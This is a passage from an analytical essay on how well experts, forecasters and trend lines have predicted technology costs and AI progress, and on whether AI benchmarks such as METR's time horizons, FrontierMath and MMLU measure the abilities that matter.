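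McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2020), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, likewise say that statistical models can be accurate with plenty of data but may fail when data are sparse or changing fast. People usually turn to experts in those situations, but the experts may do no better, because a lack of past cases makes it hard for a person to learn as well as hard to fit a formula.

The lesson about consistency does apply to AGI. An expert can write down what they think AGI requires and how fast each part is improving, then calculate a date from those assumptions. The assumptions may all be wrong, but the date won't depend on whether a survey asks about occupations or tasks.

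### Forecasts of technology costs

The closest test for AI forecasts comes from forecasts of the cost of other technologies. These also predict technical progress, and many are old enough to check against what happened.

Two simple rules do most of the work. Under Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If c is the cost and x is total production so far, then:

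c = a·x^(−b)

Here *a* sets the starting level and *b* sets how quickly costs fall. For electric-vehicle battery packs, *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that costs fall 28% with each doubling, which makes *b* about 0.47. Under the general version of Moore's law, costs fall by a constant percentage each year, regardless of production.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available at some past date and checking it against what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts.

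The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law often makes little difference. If production doubles every two years, a 28% fall in cost with each doubling is also a 28% fall every two years, which is Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecast errors were highly correlated. It also points out that Wright's law should in principle do better in these tests, because its forecasts use the actual growth in production. Someone making a real forecast would have to predict that growth too.

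The main advantage of such rules is that people can work out how wrong they are likely to be. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk, meaning that it falls by some average amount each year plus or minus a random jolt. In the simplest version, if the jolts have a typical size of K and the average comes from m years of data, a forecast τ years ahead has a typical error of:

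K√(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future jolts, which partly cancel each other out. The second comes from error in the measured average, which throws the forecast off by more each year. With 20 years of data and jolts of about 10%, a typical forecast is off by a factor of 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten and 1.9 after twenty. This assumes that the underlying rate doesn't change. A law or an invention that changed it could make the error much larger.

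### Experts against models

Jing Meng and three colleagues made the first systematic comparison of expert and model forecasts of technology costs in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies as nuclear power, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which make hydrogen from water. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, structured surveys that ask specialists for a range of possible values as well as a best guess. The models were four versions of Wright's and Moore's laws. Meng and her colleagues produced forecasts from various starting years, using one approach at a time, and compared them with actual costs in 2019.

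The models forecast costs better than the experts overall. Each forecast gave a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the true cost nine times in ten. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts'. The models' median forecasts were also closer to the average observed cost for five of the six technologies.

Neither approach did very well, though. For five of the six technologies, costs had fallen further by 2019 than either approach's median forecast had suggested. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is that policies and markets changed across the whole energy sector. Past data couldn't reflect those changes, and the experts didn't predict them either.

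Six technologies is a small sample, and some of them influence one another, so they aren't six independent tests. None of the forecasts looked more than ten years ahead. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the researchers say their result doesn't show that models are better in all or most cases. They add that experts are often the only source of information on a technology so new that nobody has collected data on it.

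Meng and colleagues also compared forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies and found that the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. A narrow range is better only if it is accurate, and the experts' earlier ranges had missed the actual values too often. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident. A reader of an AGI forecast might reasonably widen the experts' range before moving its midpoint.

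### Which way experts err

*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes 1,100 expert forecasts related to electric trucks, which together predicted that battery packs would cost about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. The paper recommends using learning curves instead, because Wright's law fits past battery prices almost perfectly (R² = 0.99).

That fit is less impressive than it sounds, because fitting a curve to known prices is much easier than predicting them. The paper's own forecast for 2050 also shows how much a long extrapolation depends on judgement. The forecast price of $27 requires about four more doublings of production, which would take about six years at the paper's growth rate of 60% a year. If both trends continued unchanged until 2050, a pack would cost around 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Hardly anyone would believe that,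 so a forecaster has to judge when growth will slow down, which the past trend doesn't show.

Experts on wind power made a similar mistake. According to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021), costs fell far faster after a 2015 survey than the experts had predicted. With five years of results to learn from, experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half what the earlier survey had forecast. AI researchers also brought their forecast dates forward sharply after ChatGPT appeared.

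Experts were too pessimistic about batteries and wind power, but too optimistic about nuclear reactors. *How predictable is technological progress?* points out that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Nobody knows in advance which of these technologies AGI will resemble, so the record gives no simple correction to apply to experts' dates for AGI.

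*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* looked back at lists of coming breakthroughs in MIT's magazine *Technology Review* and found that these predictions had also done badly. It suggests that watching how technologies become economically feasible might work better, for example by tracking how fast electronic components improve. This is an argument for using indicators, but it draws on the history of computers and lasers, and the magazine's failure doesn't show that indicators would have succeeded.

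### Asking experts smaller questions

Researchers on energy costs have also tried combining expert judgement with models. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that experts do poorly when asked directly for the future cost of a new technology, but can reliably judge some of its features. It describes a 2024 method from Sievert and colleagues, who ask experts how complex each component's design is and how much it needs to be customised for each site. They then look up how quickly costs have fallen for technologies with similar features, and use that rate for the new one.

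Sievert and colleagues tested their method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. Between 83% and 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. This is encouraging, but the test may overstate the method's accuracy, because experts today already know that solar panels became cheap, and this may influence how simple they rate them.

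Forecasters could do something similar for AI. An engineer can say how long a typical experiment takes, or whether the tasks in a benchmark resemble those in their own job, even if they may have no idea when AGI will arrive. Those answers can go into a calculation, and other people can check some of them within weeks. But AI forecasters lack the last part of Sievert's method, the table of similar technologies and how quickly they improved. They could look up dozens of machines that make or store electricity, but they have no comparable list of machines that learned to do most human work.

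## How forecasters did on AI questions that have been settled

Since 2021, several groups have asked people to predict AI test scores, company revenue and similar quantities a few months or years ahead. Many of those predictions can now be checked, which shows how well people forecast AI itself rather than chess or wind turbines. AI usually progressed faster than the forecasters expected, though some groups of forecasters made much larger errors than others.

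In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to forecast scores on AI benchmarks, including MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The combined forecast for MATH in mid-2022 was 12.7%, but the best model reached about 50%. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on such tests from 2021 to 2023, with actual scores far into the upper tail of their predicted ranges.

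The narrow ranges were a worse failure than the low best guess, because they gave 50% very little chance. Forecasters could have kept their best guess of 12.7% and still warned people that 50% might happen by giving it a fair chance.

### A tournament in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was much larger. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity, and is the exercise in which Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion changed few minds. Of its 172 questions, 38 had settled by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred:

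| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were closely related, because the same advances in language models improved scores on all of them, so they amount to one large surprise for both groups. If they had been unrelated, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

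Superforecasters may have done worse because they learned their skill on geopolitical questions. Most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In world politics, the dramatic event that everyone is discussing usually doesn't happen within the year, so a good forecaster learns to give it a low probability. That habit would make forecasts less accurate in a field where dramatic events keep happening.

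The experts may have forecast AI progress more accurately because they knew more about AI, or because specialists tend to expect faster progress in their own field. On the tournament's climate technology questions, specialists also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but there they were less accurate. The median specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Specialists expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

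The specialists expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. As a result, their forecasts were closer on AI, which advanced quickly, but further off on climate technology, which did not. Across the settled questions, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The specialists' advantage on AI may therefore come partly from a tendency to expect rapid change in their own field, which would make their forecasts worse if AI progress slowed.

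### Simple rules against people

The tournament also compared people's forecasts with two rules that need no knowledge of the subject. One predicts that nothing will change, and the other that the current trend will continue. Individual superforecasters and specialists did not beat either rule.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of "no change", but it did not beat a forecast that the trend would continue.

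Critics of expert dates could easily overstate this result, because it covers all 38 questions, and many of those asked about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of "no change" is very hard to beat on whether an unlikely disaster will happen within three years. On the four AI questions it would have done very badly, since it would have predicted even less progress than the superforecasters did. The overall result also doesn't show how well a trend line would have done on those four, which depends on the trend someone chose in 2022.

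An older Metaculus analysis of all the AI forecasts on its site was more favorable to forecasters. It found that the site's combined predictions clearly beat naive baselines. However, Metaculus was evaluating its own forecasts, and a naive baseline may be easier to beat than a well-chosen trend line.

The participants lost to a simple rule, but they still seem to have known something about the subject. Educated members of the public answered the same sort of questions and scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

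### One year ahead

In a shorter test, 421 volunteers forecast at the start of 2025 where AI would stand at the end of the year. This is the same group whose median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030, so they were hardly a cross-section of expert opinion. Most were early in their careers and had heard about the survey from a newsletter or on social media. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. The starting scores below include OpenAI's o3, announced just before the year began.

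| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
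| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These are good forecasts by the standards of the field, especially on the benchmarks. The volunteers even overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Some had reasonably argued that companies work hard to raise their scores on that test and that scores usually climb quickly through the middle of the scale, but the actual score was lower than these arguments suggested.

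The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath involved some luck. People who answered before o3 appeared had a median roughly 30% below the eventual result, while those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. These errors partly offset each other in the overall median of 40%. The starting score of 24% was also shaky, because it came from OpenAI's own testing. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%.

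The forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, although they were only looking a year ahead. Part of the problem was that the survey gave them an old starting figure. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together were already earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year. Even from that figure, the growth that many of the volunteers expected when they explained their forecasts would have been too low. They expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to $19.2 billion at most, but it grew about 4.8 times.

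They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from "medium" to "high" for the risk that its models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but OpenAI did raise it.

About a third of the volunteers also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, 86% or 87% of these ranges did contain it. The share was 70% on Cybench and 58% on revenue. The volunteers did much better than the energy experts, whose ranges for future costs often missed. But all the ranges on one question are tested against the same outcome, so hundreds of ranges on seven questions give much less evidence about calibration than their number might suggest.

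### A standing panel

The most ambitious attempt to measure the accuracy of AI forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. Its first surveys drew on 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy and colleagues write precise rules for settling each question and pay people partly according to their accuracy. They also ask about near and distant dates, to test whether people who are right about next year make different forecasts for 2040.

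Some of the panel's forecasts for 2030 can already be judged. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts expected AI to reach 90%. The score was 94% by September 2026, according to Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and has since compared its forecasts, including his own, with the results.

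Todd forecast that the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 would be 32%, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score had already reached about 40% by the end of 2025. The 2025 volunteers, who were mostly junior and had been asked months earlier, had forecast that almost exactly. Highly qualified people on the panel were therefore less accurate than enthusiasts who expected AGI soon. The enthusiasts might have understood AI better, or it might only be that people who expect fast progress do well in years when progress is fast.

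Forecasters also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of problems from programming contests. Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the average for every group, but AI reached 53% a year before that date.

The panel also underestimated how fast time horizons would grow. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. That was already above the public's forecast and within 25 minutes of the other two.

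Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached a rate of $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now.

Most people on the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure turned out to be 5.7%. But the survey gave them a figure of about 2% for late 2024, which researchers later revised to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the figures are comparable, people underestimated the share because they started from too low a number, and they overestimated its growth, since they expected it to double and it grew by only about 40%.

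### The missed mathematics forecasts

Forecasters made their largest errors on mathematical research. In the December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 as the most important in mathematics, and people solved only one in the next 25 years. Todd reports that an AI from OpenAI seems to have solved another, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems.

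The panel answered a similar question in August and September 2025, when it had more evidence to go on. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave much the same answers. AI had recently reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, but one mathematician on the panel pointed out that a Millennium problem can take up a whole career, whereas a gifted teenager can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon using known techniques.

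Many of the more skeptical forecasters relied on the historical record of one solution in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The first two figures are nearly the same as the median expert's answers. The experts may not have done this calculation, but their short-range forecasts were about what someone would get by assuming that mathematics would continue at its old pace and that AI would be involved in whatever was solved next.

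The question depended on whether AI mathematicians were about to appear. A historical rate is usually a good starting point for a forecast, but this one covered 25 years of work by human mathematicians and gave no evidence about AI.

Some of the caution came from the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Several people thought this made 2027 nearly impossible whatever AI could do. A similar problem affects Metaculus' question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In June 2026 its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035, and they may have allowed some of that time for journal publication.

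Todd's own forecast was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. This was a reasonable view that many mathematicians shared. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

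### Which trend?

Many of the people who were wrong had been extending trends, including the volunteers who expected AI revenue to triple, so these misses are weaker evidence for trend lines over judgement than they appear. The panel's forecast of time horizons also looks very much like a trend line. Going from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 at the end of December means doubling about every seven months, the rate METR had reported in its first results. Doubling every four months, closer to the more recent rate, gives about 6.4 hours. Todd predicted 6, and in October he thought that was on track.

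Choosing between these two rates was harder at the time than it looks now. Todd says his earlier forecasts were too slow mainly because AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last. His forecasts often ended up about halfway between the old rate and the new one, but progress continued at the faster rate. A forecast in the middle is sensible if both rates are equally likely, but it will be wrong whichever one holds.

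Some forecasts predicted slower progress than even the old trend. In the same survey that asked about the end of 2026, the median expert expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success in 2030. Superforecasters said 2028, and the public said 2037. Doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours reaches eight hours in about September 2027. The experts' short-range answer was consistent with that trend, but their longer-range answer implied slower growth. They may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but they would at least have had to state them if they had started from a simple trend line.

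Todd's second mistake was not fully appreciating that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. On many tests, a steady gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor, rather than adding a constant number of points. If the odds double at each step, a model that starts at 2% goes to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84% and then 91%. Someone who expected every step to add two points, as the first did, would predict 20% at the end instead of 91%.

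By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and he thinks his forecasts improved. So a trend line would probably have been more accurate about AI than most people over these 18 months, if the forecaster used the recent rate and the right scale. Both choices took judgement, and the right ones are much easier to see in October 2026 than they were at the time.

Company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, later identified as the one about fluid flow. He expected it to take 12 to 18 months. OpenAI's system seems to have solved it about 20 months after his statement. Many of the panel's more hopeful forecasters had treated the statement as strong evidence, while the skeptical ones mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. If the solution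 holds up, Hassabis's statement was a better guide in this case than the historical rate.

Forecasters can expect too much even when progress is fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measured progress at about three-quarters of the pace in their own very rapid scenario. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low, however. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

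Anyone who always predicts rapid progress will score well when progress is rapid. The climate specialists were just as optimistic about their own technology and did badly. A leading forecaster's record over 18 months can't show whether they would foresee a slowdown.

### From scores to dates

One way to choose between an AGI date of 2030 and one of 2060 is to trust the forecaster with the best record on settled questions. To test this approach, the Forecasting Research Institute divided the 2022 tournament's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 settled questions and compared their views on the dangers facing humanity by 2100. The most accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the rest, and the correlations were all close to zero.

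This is a weak test of whether short-range forecasting skill carries over to long-range questions. The participants were fairly similar in accuracy, and 38 questions on many subjects measure each person's skill only roughly, so the test could easily have missed a real connection. The long-range views also concerned risks rather than AGI's date. Still, the result means that nobody can use these scores to decide whose long-range views to trust.

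The 2025 volunteers allow a more direct comparison because they gave dates for human-level machine intelligence. On the benchmark questions, where higher scores are better, those who expected it by 2030 averaged −0.014 and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. This difference is tiny compared with the range of individual scores, about −6 to 2, and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.39).

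Epoch AI suggests that the two groups might do equally well because people who expect AGI late don't necessarily expect slow progress on benchmarks. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades away, disagrees with Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. Two such people could predict the same benchmark scores for the next three years and still give AGI dates decades apart, so scoring those predictions wouldn't distinguish between them.

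More of the tournament's questions settle in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. One outcome will be only weak evidence of which group is better at predicting when AGI will arrive.

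## Whether the indicators measure the abilities that matter

Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland disagree about how much a high benchmark score shows. Researchers call this a question of validity, the degree to which an indicator reflects the ability people take it to show. A thermometer in direct sunlight gives precise, repeatable readings, but not of the air temperature. AI tests have several validity problems, and better tests can fix some of them, though usually with trade-offs.

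### Tests that wear out

A test stops being useful once the best models all score close to the maximum, which researchers call saturation. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes this happening to MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. In 2020 GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting the score. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score higher by answering correctly.

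MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, then helped write a harder test called Humanity's Last Exam. The best score at its release in early 2025 was 13.4%, according to Lee, and by April 2026 it was 44.7%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools. The best models have nearly saturated FrontierMath too. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so forecasters can't get a ten-year trend from any one of them.

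Contamination is harder to spot than saturation. It happens when a test's questions and answers get into the text a model learns from, so the model can remember an answer instead of working it out. Suppose a third of a test's answers have leaked, and every model gets those right from memory. A model that can really solve 40% of such questions will score 60%, and a successor that can solve 70% will score 80%. The leak raises both scores but shrinks the measured improvement from 30 points to 20. If the answers instead leak after the first model is trained but before the second is, the scores are 40% and 80%, and the measured improvement grows to 40 points. Without knowing when the answers leaked, nobody can tell whether the trend overstates or understates progress.

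Companies can also raise a score without seeing any of the questions. Once customers compare models on a particular test, a company has a reason to train its models on similar problems. A model that practises fixing software faults probably does get better at it, so this isn't exactly cheating, but the model's score may rise faster than its ability to do anything else.

Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that get new questions every month, tests that generate questions at the moment of use, and question sets under strict access controls. All of these make memorised answers much less useful, but a company can still train its models on the same kind of question. Outsiders also can't check secret questions for mistakes, and people found the errors in MMLU by reading it.

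### When the tasks run out

METR designed its time horizon to avoid saturation by putting very easy and very hard tasks on one scale, but the measure still has a ceiling. The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, so METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it can do. If a model can do nearly every task in the collection, the estimate becomes uncertain, because the results are consistent with a horizon just above the longest tasks or far above them.

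METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is over three and a half doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours, as he remembered it, to 8 or 20. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real.

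Marcus pointed out in May, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that Anthropic's Mythos had exceeded the range of METR's tasks only at the 50% success level. At 80%, its horizon was a few hours, well within that range, so METR could still have tracked progress by requiring a higher success rate.

To measure the 50% horizon, though, METR needed longer tasks. The tasks behind its original estimates had mostly taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR had enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but admitted that it still had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do. Longer tasks are expensive because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

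The November 2026 update partly fixed this problem. It added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, so METR could again estimate time horizons for the best public models, at up to 27 hours. But according to Newsroom America, the lengths of these tasks are themselves estimates, so errors in them would make the horizons wrong too. The fix may also be temporary. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will pass 160 hours, or a month of full-time work, in about nine months, and METR will need tasks that long by the summer of 2027.

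### Tidy tasks

Testing AI on longer tasks doesn't help if they are the wrong kind of task. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin, January 2026) argues that METR's results show almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace office workers. A computer can score every METR task. The AI doesn't have to deal with people or systems with different goals, and nothing changes unless the AI changes it. Few tasks penalize a single mistake or limit the AI's resources. Real engineering often has all the difficulties that these tasks lack or rarely include.

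Witkin took this list from METR's own paper. METR also scored its tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that the longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On the messier half of the tasks, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

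METR answers that the models did worse on messy tasks but improved at a similar rate. If that holds generally, messiness delays AI by a roughly fixed amount, and the trend is still a good guide to the speed of progress. But the evidence stops at a messiness of 8, and most of the work Witkin has in mind is probably messier. Second Thoughts compares AI skills to manufactured goods, whose costs fall at different rates, and suggests that AI may improve more slowly at some kinds of work. The 30% figure describes models from early 2025 and earlier, when the longest horizon was about an hour, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do.

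The way models are trained gives a reason to expect them to improve fastest on tidy tasks. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check success quickly, which also makes a task convenient for a benchmark. Benchmarks therefore tend to cover the work best suited to this training. METR's November tasks extended somewhat beyond such work. Models failed to design useful evaluations, and they also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks but said that much more work is needed.

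Witkin's harshest criticism concerns the people METR timed. The 140 engineers came mainly from the professional network of METR's staff, and each attempted about four tasks. In the middle of the scale, METR used 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, or about three per task. It paid by the hour, so slower workers earned more. Those tasks came from a larger collection, about a third of which had public solutions, so models may have memorised some of the solutions.

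The pay was less odd than it sounds, because METR also offered bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for finishing quickly and successfully. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people it paid as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with no background in the project could do in two hours, so METR doesn't claim to have measured the average engineer.

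The timing errors matter more if they are proportionally larger on longer tasks. If everyone took twice as long as necessary, every time horizon would be twice too long, but horizons would still double just as often. If people were efficient on five-minute tasks but wasted three-quarters of their time on eight-hour ones, the trend would exaggerate AI's progress. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that uncertainty in the human times hardly affected the doubling rate, though it couldn't rule out every bias of this kind. Witkin is right that the graph's hours are an unreliable guide to any particular job. But his claim that they show almost nothing goes too far, because METR has since removed or corrected dozens of faulty tasks and still finds rapid growth.

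### Nine minutes at Google

Data on real work provide a more direct check on the benchmarks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times longer for Google (roughly six hours) and 33 times longer for OpenAI (roughly nine hours).

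Naam estimated those six- and nine-hour figures, rather than measuring them, from scores on Epoch's capability index, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. An error of five points would halve or double the estimates, which matters but couldn't by itself explain a gap of 33 or 41 times.

OpenAI explained how it got its figures in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and updated them in a November post with the same title. An AI classifier examined what researchers had asked their coding agents to do and judged whether the agents had succeeded. The September post sorts the tasks by "the estimated time a human would take", but nobody timed a person doing them. It leaves out cases where the outcome was uncertain. According to Naam, Google's chart was similar but covered only one period.

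Several differences between these figures and METR's could produce a large gap even if the AI were equally good at both.

METR times people who are new to the project. Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, that METR's staff were about ten times as fast as its contractors at maintenance tasks on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who knows the code, a job that METR would call ten hours long might count as one hour at OpenAI. Dividing Naam's ratios by ten leaves gaps of about threefold and fourfold. Naam accepts that the difference might be as much as tenfold and stresses that his gaps are bigger. But the tenfold figure comes from one organisation's code, and OpenAI doesn't specify how experienced its hypothetical human is.

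Every benchmark task comes with full instructions, and somebody has normally checked that it has a solution, but a busy researcher may ask for something vague or impossible. If 15% of the requests an AI gets at work are hopeless, whatever their length, a 50% horizon of 64 minutes falls to 42 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes falls to less than 3. To succeed 80% of the time overall, the AI has to succeed on 94% of the reasonable requests, which it can do only when they are very short. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and found that his overall conclusions hardly changed. He describes no such adjustment for Google.

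A few hopeless requests affect the 80% horizon so much that the 50% horizon is worth checking too. OpenAI's November post gives success rates for two lengths of task. The last two columns of this table are a rough calculation that draws METR's curve through those rates, treating the two groups as tasks of about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes.

| 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
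|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

METR's 27 hours for the best public models is about twelve times the October figure for 50% success. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but a tenfold difference in the speed of the humans would account for most of the gap. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown far more slowly than benchmark trends imply. That seems right at 80% success. At 50%, the horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. This is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, but it is still substantial growth.

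Agents' overall success rate depends partly on which tasks people delegate to them. Agents at OpenAI succeeded in 79% of requests to monitor a training run and 25% of requests to write code for serving models to users. If three-quarters of the requests are for monitoring and the rest are for serving code, the overall success rate is about 66%. If researchers start to trust the agents more and the split becomes half and half, the rate falls to 52%, even though the agents are no worse at either task. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The choice of tasks can also make the agents look more capable than they are. Researchers presumably don't delegate work that they expect the agents to do badly, and high-level planning was a tiny part of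 what agents produced in the September data.

Other features of the data suggest that AI is less useful than the success rates imply. An AI judged the results and may have been too generous. The uncertain cases that OpenAI left out may have included more failures than successes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. In the six months before September, a person stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

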